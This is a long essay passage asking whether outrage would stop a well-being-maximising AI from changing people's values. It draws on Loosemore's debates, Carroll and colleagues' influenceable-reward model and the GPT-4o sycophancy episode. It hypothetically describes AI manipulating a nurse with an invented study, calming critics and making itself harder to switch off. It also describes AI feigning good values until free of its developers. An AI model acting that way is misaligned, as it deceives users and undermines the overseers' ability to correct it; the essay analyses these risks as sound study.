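Opposition to abortion did not fade after the Supreme Court legalised it across the United States in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. In 1975 Gallup found that 22% of Americans wanted abortion to be illegal in all circumstances, and in 2021 the figure was still 19%. Opponents marched in Washington every January, built organisations, and supported politicians who promised to appoint sympathetic judges. In 2022 the court overturned the decision.

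The difference may lie in what people objected to. Many Stockholm drivers expected the charge to make their own lives worse, and found that it didn't. Opponents of abortion believed that it killed someone, and they could not learn from living under *Roe* that the harm was smaller than they had feared. Churches and a major political party also kept them organised.

Outrage at an AI's attempt to change values could fade or last. The nurse might object at first, get used to evening work, and then forget that she had minded, much like the drivers. But people who think manipulating someone is wrong in itself would have reason to stay angry however contented she became. Their anger could constrain the AI only if they were numerous and organised, and the AI had not changed their views too.

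### How anger becomes a constraint

Anger can stop an AI only if it reaches someone who controls the AI and has a reason to give way. Companies sometimes give way quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it absurdly flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings on replies. People noticed a change in how an AI treated them, complained, and got it reversed, much as Alerus would have hoped.

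The larger protest came four months later and had the opposite aim. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were distraught, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued the older model, and within days paying customers could use it again. Outrage had constrained the company, but the users were protesting to keep an AI that many people found too eager to please.

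Alerus assumed that outraged people would try to shut the AI down, but some of them might defend an AI that had made itself a valued companion. For example, if a regulator tried to withdraw the assistant that was slowly changing the nurse's priorities, she might sign a petition to keep it.

This outrage didn't constrain OpenAI for long either. In February 2026 the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Some protested as bitterly as before, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

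Laws can hold after public attention has moved on. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission first proposed a ban of this kind in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it didn't take a scandal over chatbots to produce one. The conditions are strict, as the nurse's case shows if the AI lies to her about a study on children's bedtimes:

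| What the ban requires | The nurse's case |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | The AI invented a study |
| The technique appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision | Probably, since she relied on the study |
| She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made | She takes the better-paid job |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Hard to prove, since she earns more and gets used to the hours |

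All four conditions have to hold. The Act's introductory text describes significant harm mainly as harm to physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and the nurse might suffer none of these. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Ordinary persuasion remains legal under the Commission's guidelines. The ban therefore protects people from harmful decisions more than it protects their values, and an AI that left everyone content with their new values might never break it.

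Other rules concentrate on disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to say the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are children to take a break, and they must have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Legislators acted after parents said chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths, not because anyone's values had changed.

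Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure is enough. In their analysis, the AI accounts on Reddit relied far more on outside sources and claims of authority than human users typically did, and labeling the accounts as AI would have left most of those techniques in place. They would like auditors to examine how an AI makes itself credible, as well as whether people know they are dealing with one. Auditors could then detect manipulation that no user had noticed, without anyone having to get angry first.

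All these constraints act on the people who build and run AI systems. OpenAI feared losing customers, and the Zurich researchers faced legal demands and the loss of their reputations. The models on Reddit stopped arguing because their operators stopped using them, and users' anger did not directly change how the models behaved.

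## Would outrage stop an AI that maximises well-being?

Alerus had in mind an AI that would count people's anger as a failure in itself, even if nobody could switch the AI off. This is a more direct constraint than pressure on the AI's operators.

Unlike the Nazis, an AI that maximises well-being would gain nothing by crushing resistance, because everyone who hated living under the new order would still lower total well-being. Alerus asked one critic to suppose that the Nazis had won the war. Huge numbers of people would still have died fighting them, and many survivors would have been miserable, so the Nazis' plan would have failed by this AI's measure. He also cited the thread as evidence of how people would react, since his critics were already describing an AI that replaced humanity with easily satisfied people as a doomsday scenario.

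On this version of the argument, people's outrage would be enough to constrain the AI, even if nobody resisted successfully. That would be an advantage over many other defences against a dangerous AI, which depend on somebody noticing the danger and being able to act.

But an AI can care about people's outrage and still go ahead, just as a father can care that his daughter is screaming and still have her vaccinated. One of Alerus's critics guessed that Lenin had understood people better than most and had sincerely believed he was leading the world to prosperity and an end to class war, yet opposition from peasants did not stop him. Alerus could fairly answer that Lenin was wrong about the benefits, while his AI would predict them well. But an AI that predicted accurately would still hold back only if the harm outweighed the benefits.

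### Weighing the outrage

The AI's decision comes down to a sum for each person, added up over everyone:

net effect = expected gain from the new values − expected cost of the outrage

An AI that maximises well-being would go ahead with changing people's values, despite the outrage, if the total effect on well-being were positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outrage lowers the average person's well-being by 3 points a year for 5 years, while the new values raise it by 1 point a year for 50 years, starting at the same time. The loss of 15 points is smaller than the gain of 50, so the AI would go ahead for a net gain of 35.

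The result may change if the AI discounts the future, which means giving later well-being less weight. At a discount rate of 10%, a point n years from now counts as 1 ÷ 1.1ⁿ of a point today, and a yearly amount that lasts n years adds up to:

discounted total = yearly amount × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

| Assumptions | Cost of outrage | Gain from new values | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage is certain, no discount | 15 | 50 | goes ahead |
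| Outrage is certain, 10% discount | 11.4 | 9.9 | refrains |
| 10% chance of outrage, no discount | 1.5 | 50 | goes ahead |
| 10% chance of outrage, 10% discount | 1.1 | 9.9 | goes ahead |
| Outrage is certain, no discount, but the gain shrinks by 10% a year | 15 | 9.9 | refrains |

If the points are on a scale of 0 to 10, an average drop of 3 points for five years would be a national catastrophe, so the example is generous to Alerus. The AI still goes ahead in the first case because the new values last ten times as long as the outrage, though anything over 15 years would be enough.

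In the second case, the AI refrains only because of the discount, and it would go ahead if the rate were below about 8.2%. It is hard to see why its rate would be so high. Many utilitarians think a person's happiness matters equally whenever it happens, so an AI that simply maximises the total wouldn't discount at all. Its designers could add a discount as a safety measure, but at 10%, a point 50 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a point today. The AI would then let someone lose 100 points 50 years from now to spare her a loss of one point today.

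The third and fourth cases depend on how likely outrage is. With no discount, even certain outrage wouldn't stop the AI. With the 10% discount, the chance of outrage would have to be above about 87% to stop it. People have failed to notice secret persuaders before, so an AI might well estimate a lower chance.

The last case is the most encouraging for Alerus, because it doesn't rely on an arbitrary discount. If people drift back towards their old values, the outrage still does its full harm, but most of the benefit disappears. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that much of any change would fade, probably faster than 10% a year.

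### The risk of failure

Alerus's point that an AI would need to be very confident of winning a war also applies to persuasion. If outrage is certain and the plan has a probability s of working, the net effect per person is:

50 × s − 15

The AI then needs a better than 30% chance of success. No experiment has shown an AI lastingly changing how people rank their values, so a well-being-maximising AI with today's abilities might reasonably leave those values alone. Alerus's argument therefore gives less protection as AI gets better at persuasion.

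The AI could also test its plan on a few people first. Suppose it tries to change 1,000 people, and the worst result is that each of them loses 15 points, or 15,000 altogether. If the test works and the AI repeats it on 8 billion people, the net benefit at 35 points each is 280 billion. A one in 18 million chance of success would be enough to justify the test. Outrage could spread well beyond the people in the test, as it did after Facebook's experiment on moods. But even if a million people became angry enough to lose 15 points each, a chance of about one in 19,000 would be enough.

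This calculation assumes that a result from 1,000 people would hold for everyone and that anger would be the only harm from a failed test. If people shut the AI down after catching it, they would also lose whatever good it was doing them.

### Changes that nobody notices

The AI might avoid outrage by changing people too slowly to provoke it. In a later LessWrong debate, a commenter imagined an AI that offers people slightly tastier food, then something a little more pleasurable, until they agree to direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Most people would refuse that last step if the AI proposed it at the start. The nurse might likewise agree to one evening shift a month, then two, and never face a choice between her job and her children's bedtimes.

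Alerus could reply that a slow plan gives people more time to discover it. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that somebody exposes the plan, and that exposure brings the full 15 points of outrage and ends all further gains. In each year before exposure, the AI can expect to gain 1 × (1 − h) and lose 15 × h. It goes ahead if:

1 − h > 15 × h

This is true whenever h, the yearly chance of exposure, is below one in 16, or 6.25%. At that rate, the chance of exposure within 50 years is about 96%. So the AI could expect to be caught eventually and still go ahead, because by then it would probably have produced enough extra well-being to outweigh the loss from exposure.

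Alerus's better reply is that people object to being deceived whether or not they find out. The nurse presumably wants the people and machines she trusts to be honest with her. If an AI lies to her for 50 years, her life may be going worse by her own standards throughout, just as a man's life may be going worse if his wife has secretly stopped loving him. Suppose she loses 1 point a year while the deception lasts. This cancels the gain completely, and a longer future doesn't help the AI, because the loss grows at the same rate as the gain.

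This reply requires well-being to include more than feelings. Alerus said that well-being depends on facts about each person's mind. Her wish for honesty is such a fact, but whether anyone is deceiving her is a fact outside her mind. If her well-being is only what she feels, a lie she never discovers doesn't reduce it. She must also still object after the AI has tried to persuade her, or her objection must continue to count after she has dropped it. Whether it continues to count depends on whether the AI judges her life by her old values or her new ones. And an AI that persuaded her honestly, in small steps, might give her nothing to object to.

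### Anger that the AI can talk away

One commenter disliked the idea of an AI that avoids whatever causes mass outrage. He pointed out that many groups would prefer him not to exist as he was, and he didn't want their anger to determine what he could do or be. Alerus answered that such outrage is limited, that other people's views counterbalance it, and that the AI would do better to encourage tolerance than to restrict the commenter.

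This is a humane answer, but it undermines his main argument, because encouraging tolerance means changing the people who are outraged. If the AI may respond that way to a bigot's anger at his neighbour, nothing in its goal stops it from responding the same way to the nurse's anger at the AI. Both kinds of anger lose it points, which it can recover either by giving people what they want or by persuading them to stop minding.

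The AI might go ahead despite outrage if it could calm people slightly faster. In the case with certain outrage and a 10% discount, it refrained because the loss from outrage was 11.4 and the gain was 9.9. If it could calm people in four years instead of five, the loss would fall to 9.5 and it would go ahead. Calming people would also be easier than changing a broad value, because anger at an AI is an attitude, and current models have proved best at shifting attitudes.

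The best reply is that people rarely trust reassurance from whoever made them angry. Journalists and rival companies would keep drawing attention to the subject, and anyone who discovered that the AI was also trying to manage their anger would have a second reason to be angry. This should protect people while they have other sources of information and are still suspicious of the AI. It would offer less protection to someone who already confides in the AI and thinks its critics are unfair.

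### People who don't exist yet

The AI could leave everyone's values alone and still raise total well-being by adding people who are easy to please. Suppose each newcomer enjoys 8 points a year for 50 years, or 400 points. If the plan outrages existing people as badly as in the earlier example, each of them loses 15 points, so one newcomer offsets the outrage of about 26 people.

Alerus replies that existing people would hate this and might shut the AI down. This reply works well for an AI that can only talk. Such an AI can't create new beings itself, so it would have to persuade parents to have more children, or engineers to build digital minds that could feel happiness. Neither would be easy to hide, and ordinary babies are not especially easy to satisfy.

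Telling the AI to maximise average well-being instead of the total may not help. Suppose that 100 people have 6 points of well-being each, and their anger lowers this to 5.7. If the AI adds 100 newcomers with 8 points each, the average rises to 6.85. A goal that counted only people already alive would remove this incentive to add newcomers, but an AI with that goal would ignore the well-being of anyone born later.

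### Harm or danger?

An AI might avoid outrage because it regards people's distress as bad, or because angry people might switch it off. Alerus used both reasons, sometimes in the same comment. They lead to the same behaviour in many situations, but not in all of them:

| Situation | An AI that counts anger as harm | An AI that only fears shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A million people with no political influence are furious | has a strong reason to stop | has little reason to stop |
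| Ten engineers who control the off switch are mildly suspicious | has hardly any reason to stop | has a strong reason to stop |
| Everyone is furious, but nobody can switch the AI off any more | has a strong reason to stop | has no reason to stop |
| Nobody has noticed anything | has no reason to stop | has no reason to stop |

Only the first motive is specific to an AI that cares about well-being. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would also avoid angering people who could turn it off. Sotala suggests that many people may behave decently largely because others hold them accountable, and worries that an AI could similarly learn good behaviour that is useful only while humans have power over it.

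For an AI that maximises well-being, however, shutdown can be a loss in human terms as well. Suppose that its medical research and other help give each person 5 points a year, or 250 over 50 years. If outrage leads to an immediate shutdown with probability d, everyone loses this help along with any benefit from new values:

net effect = 50 × (1 − d) − 15 − 250 × d = 35 − 300 × d

The AI now refrains if the chance of shutdown is above about 12%, although the outrage alone wouldn't have stopped it. This strengthens Alerus's case as long as people can shut the AI down. It also means that the AI values staying switched on at 250 points per person, so it would have a reason to make itself harder to switch off. Once it had succeeded, only the 15 points of outrage would count against the plan.

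### Does protest show that the plan is a mistake?

All these calculations treat outrage as a drawback, but it might also be evidence that the AI has misunderstood something. Loosemore (2014) defended a view of this kind in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, whose title refers to a popular story in which an AI programmed to make people happy connects them all to a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore found it incoherent to imagine an AI that is clever enough to be unstoppable but thinks kindness could mean forcing people into something they violently reject.

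His argument has four steps:

1. A highly intelligent AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it can't examine every possibility.
2. If its builders protest that a plan is the opposite of what they intended, this is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. An AI that carried on regardless would be treating its own conclusions as beyond error. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
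4. This doctrine contradicts what the AI knows about itself, so it would notice the contradiction and change its design.

The paper concludes that even a badly designed AI would make itself safe in this way. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore says more cautiously that the redesigned AI would "probably" be safer.

Loosemore's critics accepted that an intelligent AI would know it could be wrong, but denied that this would change its goal. Rob Bensinger had already made this point in response to an earlier Loosemore essay, comparing the AI to a genie that knows what a wish meant and doesn't care. Furcas made the same reply in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* on LessWrong. The AI would understand the protests and learn that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would still pursue the goal, because they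 had built it to make people happy, not to do what programmers want.

Similarly, knowing what a process shaped us to do doesn't make us want to do it. People who learn that sex evolved because it leads to children don't stop using contraceptives.

Bensinger argued that telling an AI to do what its builders mean doesn't solve the problem, because they have to write this instruction into an early version of the system, which may not yet understand it. They can't use the finished AI's insight to design the early version that will develop into it. He accepted that an AI that really cared about its makers' intentions would be safe, but thought that building one was the problem that needed solving.

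Loosemore replied to Furcas that he had coined his phrase for exactly this behaviour, where an AI sticks to its literal goal despite massive evidence that nobody intended the result. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he was criticising, had agreed in person that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they discussed. A commenter who read this reply suggested that Loosemore was really describing goal infallibility. If an AI's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a certain pattern, arguments about true happiness or human rights can't show that it has misread the goal, although they might affect how it pursues the goal.

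Later in the same thread, Loosemore conceded that some planning methods would produce the crazy behaviour in the stories. He wasn't worried, because he thought an AI that used them would behave absurdly throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit anyone. This is more plausible than the claim that every intelligent AI would correct itself, but it is a prediction about engineering, so pointing out a logical contradiction can't prove it.

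### What Sotala made of the exchange

Sotala, who had worked on the other side of the debate, came to agree with part of Loosemore's case. An AI that took "make people happy" so literally would also misunderstand ordinary requests. If asked to put a red block on a green one, it might write a sonnet instead. Its developers would notice the problem long before it could take over the world.

Sotala used this to separate two claims that he thought *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) had conflated. The first is that an AI can harm people without hating them, merely by being indifferent to something they care about. The second is that giving an AI the right values is extremely difficult even when its builders take great care. Sotala thought the paper supported only the first claim. He defended a weaker version of the second, that human values are harder to learn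 and adopt than most other concepts.

He still thought a bad goal could survive testing. An AI with the wrong values might realise that its developers would change them if they knew, and behave well until it was free. Or it might learn values that fit every situation in its training but produce unwelcome results in new ones. A commenter on his post gave an example of both. If nobody mentions mind-altering drugs during training, "raise dopamine" could fit everything the AI has seen of human happiness. If someone then asked whether dopamine drips are a good idea, the AI would say no, because that answer pleases the person asking.

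Sotala replied that most people have never considered dopamine drips while learning their values either, yet they reject the idea at once. Whatever they learned from ordinary cases seems to cover this one too. The commenter thought people probably have some inborn help that a machine would lack. Sotala had listed that possibility himself, with empathy as a likely example, so they disagreed mainly about how serious the difficulty was.

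Language models have since provided evidence for Loosemore and Sotala's claims about understanding. They learn what people usually mean from ordinary text, and they rarely misunderstand simple requests. But the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o could probably have explained why flattery makes bad advice, and it flattered people anyway. Developers can use a model's understanding to shape its behaviour, for example by training it on its own judgements of which answers follow a set of written principles. They still have to connect understanding to behaviour deliberately, as Bensinger said, and the connection can be incomplete.

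### What each side has to assume

Loosemore's argument works only if the AI's goal depends on what people intended, or at least on what they would agree to. Otherwise the AI could know that people were protesting without treating that in itself as a reason to change course. If he can't assume such a goal, he has to claim that any AI without one would be too incompetent to be dangerous. His critics have to claim that a highly capable AI can have a goal people would reject, and that testing won't reliably reveal the mismatch. They don't have to assume that the AI is stupid or certain of its own conclusions.

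Alerus's AI avoids much of this dispute because he stipulated that it understands well-being, so it wouldn't confuse happiness with smiling faces or dopamine. When the nurse protests that she doesn't want to care less about her children, she is expressing a current feeling that the AI had already predicted and counted. If the sum still favours changing her, her protest doesn't show that the AI has made a mistake by the standard of its own goal. Her refusal could stop the AI only if the AI gave it weight beyond the well-being she loses by being angry.

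Loosemore proposed giving such refusals force through checking code, a part of the AI's program that would compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended and stop the plan if the programmers object. Yudkowsky had thought of a similar check but worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they always approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that needs permission before acting would rewire anybody without asking first. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed that efficiency came before everything else, but designers could easily give it a lower priority.

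That answer works well for brain surgery, which the AI would have to perform before it asked the question. It works less well for persuasion, because asking for permission already involves choosing what to say. The AI could ask the nurse whether it may weaken her attachment to her children, or whether she would like help feeling less guilty about work. Both questions could describe the same plan, but she would probably say no to the first and yes to the second.

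## By whose values is a change of values judged?

Suppose the nurse says yes to the gentler question and the AI's plan works. The AI then has to decide whether it has raised her well-being. Before the plan, she is home for her children's bedtime and rates her life 6 out of 10. Afterwards, she works evenings for better pay and rates her life 9. But if she had been asked beforehand to rate that second life, she would have given it a 2.

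The AI should persuade her if it compares the 9 with the 6, but leave her alone if it compares the 2 with the 6. All three ratings are accurate, so a better model of her mind wouldn't settle which comparison to use. Once an AI can change the standards by which people judge their lives, the instruction to "maximise well-being" is incomplete until someone adds a rule about whose standards count.

The two scales may not match. A guest who has learned to expect less of hotels might give a 9 to a room she once gave a 6, although the room is no better. Some of the nurse's three extra points could come from lower expectations.

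### A pill and a machine

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes an extreme version of her situation in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It works at once, costs nothing, and is guaranteed to increase how much his desires are satisfied over his lifetime. If a good life is simply one in which desires are satisfied as much as possible, he should take the pill.

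John Rawls objected to this way of thinking in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982). He thought it treated people as "bare persons", who would give up any loyalty or attachment for a life with more satisfaction. Some people may be bare persons, but Alerus's AI would treat everyone as one, including people who would hate to be one.

The pill changes what Arneson wants but leaves him with true beliefs, since he knows he is watching television. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), does the opposite. It gives people whatever experiences they already want, such as the experience of writing a great novel, while they float in a tank believing it is real. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

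Later surveys suggest that Nozick's readers had mixed motives. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked small groups of students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, as did half of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco and 87% of those told they were really in prison. If people refused Nozick's offer purely because they valued reality, nearly all the students should have chosen to leave. Many people seem to prefer whichever life they already have.

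People's answers also depend on the form of the offer. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29% of people would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill with similarly pleasant effects, and 89% would take one that helped them function better. Persuasion is more like the pills than the machine, so people may object to it less than Nozick's example suggests. Neither survey included an offer to change what people cared about, though. And if people favour the life they have, the nurse might refuse the AI's plan beforehand and refuse just as firmly to have it reversed afterwards.

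### Judging by the values she has now

The simplest protection is to rate every possible future by the nurse's present values. The AI would then compare the 2 with the 6 and would not try to change her attachment to bedtime. It could still find her a job with regular hours. It could even help her change in ways she already wanted, such as becoming more patient with her children.

Moral growth is the hardest case for this rule. By the standards of a contented slave owner in 1780, a future in which he frees his slaves and feels ashamed of his past is worse. An AI that judged by his present values would have no reason to bring that future about, and might shield him from arguments that could. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two similar mistakes in current methods. Developers may choose one set of values as a permanent target, or a personalised assistant may treat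 what its user seems to want today as what she will always want.

Some philosophers defend a milder version, on which satisfying the desires people already have is good, but creating a new desire and satisfying it has no value in itself. The AI would get no credit for the 9, because it would have created the desires behind it. This fits most people's reaction to Arneson's pill very well. But most parents would reject its implication that a child who learns to love music benefits only to the extent that this love serves desires she already had.

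### Judging by the values she will have

The opposite rule is to judge a change by the values a person holds after it, because people are often poor judges of a life they haven't tried. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* uses parenthood as its example. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect the child to change her values, so she has to ask whether her present values or her later ones should guide the choice. Many parents couldn't have imagined how much they would care, and it seems odd to ignore what they have learned.

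This rule forbids changes that people will regret and permits any change that makes them approve of it. Derek Parfit showed how much that permits in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose I make you addicted to a harmless drug and give you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you wake with an intense desire for it and satisfy that desire. You have thousands more satisfied desires, but it is hard to believe that I have made you better off. An AI that judges by later values would have an ongoing reason to do this sort of thing, because giving people desires it can satisfy is usually easier than satisfying the ones they have.

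The later self who would rate evening work a 9 will exist only if the AI changes the nurse's values, so leaving the nurse alone doesn't let that self down. Someone might reply that this later self is as real as her present one, just as her retired self is when she pays into a pension, but she will retire whatever the AI does.

People also lower their standards without any persuader. Jon Elster described this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), titled after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An *adaptive preference* is one that a person has unconsciously adjusted to what she can get. Elster contrasted such preferences with those a person deliberately trains herself to have, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

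Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a 1944 survey, taken near Calcutta the year after the great Bengal famine, in which widows and widowers reported on their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen thought the widows had learned not to expect or complain about much. An AI that used these answers to allocate medical care would have given priority to the widowers.

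Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. Then a government programme taught them to see their situation as unjust. At first this made them much less satisfied, and they began demanding clean water and electricity from local officials. Most people would welcome this change of values through persuasion, but an AI that maximises satisfaction would support such a programme only if it expected clean water to result.

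Nussbaum measures lives against a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. Such a list stops the AI from treating resignation as success. But it replaces subjective well-being with somebody's theory of a good life, which Alerus's AI was supposed to do without. And not every adaptation is a mistake. A violinist who loses the use of a hand will probably live better if she stops longing to perform, and she could be right to thank a friend who helped her stop.

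### Giving every moment its own judge

Perhaps each stage of a life should be judged by the values the person holds at that stage. The nurse's present values would then cover this year, and her later values would cover the years after that. This seems fair, but it would forbid a change only if the unhappy transition were very long or very bad. Suppose she has 50 years to live, and spends one year hating evening work, at 2 points a year, and 49 years enjoying it, at 9. Her total is 443, compared with 300 if the AI leaves her alone.

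Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise, in which a person takes a weighted average of how her different selves would judge a whole life. In a version with only two selves, let w be the weight on the nurse's later self:

value of the new life = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 9

This exceeds 6 only if w is more than 4/7, or about 57%, so she would refuse if she gave both selves equal weight. One natural choice, which Pettigrew discusses, is to give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. That would count against sudden or sweeping changes, including Arneson's pill.

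It is a sensible way for the nurse to think about her own decision, and it allows for moral growth without leaving the final judgment to her future self. It works less well as an instruction to an AI, because somebody has to set w. If the AI sets it, the AI determines the answer, and if the nurse does, an AI trying to change her values need only persuade her to trust her future self a little more.

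### Judging by what she would want if she knew more

A fourth rule is to judge the change by what the nurse would want if she were better informed and had thought about it properly. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B, since he would ask for it if he knew.

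In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this to humanity as a whole. His AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act on the wishes that converged. This rule avoids the worst results of the first two. It forbids the AI to exploit the nurse's ignorance with an invented study, however happy she would be afterwards. It also permits moral growth, because the slave owner might have condemned slavery if he had understood what it was like to be a slave.

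Its hardest case is someone who could reflect well and reach more than one answer. Suppose the nurse reads the memoirs of grown children who missed their mothers, and then thinks about money. She may come to care about bedtime more than ever. If she first thinks about money and what her own mother gave up, she may read the memoirs differently. She would be equally well informed either way. Fred's case is easy because his goal never changes, but the nurse is deciding what her goal should be. One commenter on *New circumstances, new values?* suspected that working out people's "true" preferences partly involves adding things that weren't there before.

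Nobody can check the answer, either, because the perfectly informed nurse doesn't exist. The AI would have to simulate her or guess, and people would have to trust an AI whose earlier mistakes or goals might have shaped the guess. Humanity's wishes might also never converge on a question like her bedtimes, in which case Yudkowsky's rule would give the AI no instruction about them.

### The same choice in mathematics

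Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) turned these disagreements into a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard tool in AI. At each step t, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function R scores what happened. In the standard version, R never changes.

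Carroll and colleagues add θ (theta), which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They write the dynamics as:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of each new state of the world and of her mind, given the present ones and the AI's action. So the AI can change the judge as well as the thing judged. The same step can get different scores from different versions of her, and the AI's designers have to decide which θ to use:

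- initial values: sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- real-time values: sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- final values: sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_final)

In one of their examples, an AI can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later stops, he goes back to normal. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracies |
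|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts out normal and the AI acts ten times. The totals are:

| Whose values count | AI always leaves him alone | AI always shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 |
| Real-time | 100 | 800 |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time values, the AI loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine, so converting Bob raises its total. Under final values, the converted Bob also approves of the first step, so his original objection isn't counted. Using his initial values protects him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have led the AI to keep him one and to pull him back if he ever drifted away.

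An AI that follows a person's initial values can even change that person's values. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he would rather do almost anything else.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best plan under it makes the person's values develop differently than if the AI had done nothing. They analyze a simple case in which a person can move from one set of values to another but not back. They prove that if the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that maximizes the sum of real-time scores will make the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead. The nurse's scores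 of 9 and 6 meet this condition.

Making the AI short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. A website that optimizes only for the next click will show its users clickbait, whereas one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid clickbait because it makes users stop trusting the site.

In all, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Main fault |
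|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards this even more |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks her values in, and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the AI | Can't credit the AI with improving on her natural development |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI little to do |
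| Myopic | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Yudkowsky's proposal belongs in the row for privileged values. The last objective, Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a solution, allows a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider the plan at least as good as inaction. This rules out converting Bob, because his normal self objects. It also rules out plenty of harmless help, and it would get stricter as the AI became more persuasive, since each new set of values the AI could talk someone into would add another version of that person who could reject the plan.

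All eight objectives either reward influence that people may not want or make the AI too cautious to be much use. The examples and their numbers are invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues think common training methods already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks roughly follow real-time values. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to following final values, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

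Their most important example for Alerus's question is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Carroll and colleagues gave her the same scores as Bob. Most people think the AI should leave Bob alone, and many think it should nudge Diana, but a formula that depends only on the scores must treat them alike. The difference must lie in something other than the scores, such as how the change happens or what it is a change to.

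### Limits on influence

More recent proposals tend to limit how an AI may pursue its goal instead of searching for the one correct judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only if it meets five conditions. The AI must not set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and she should later endorse what happened. It may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, and it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

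The limit on influence is the most relevant to persuasion. Kanwal and Tran measure influence at each moment by comparing her expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI at all:

influence at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline

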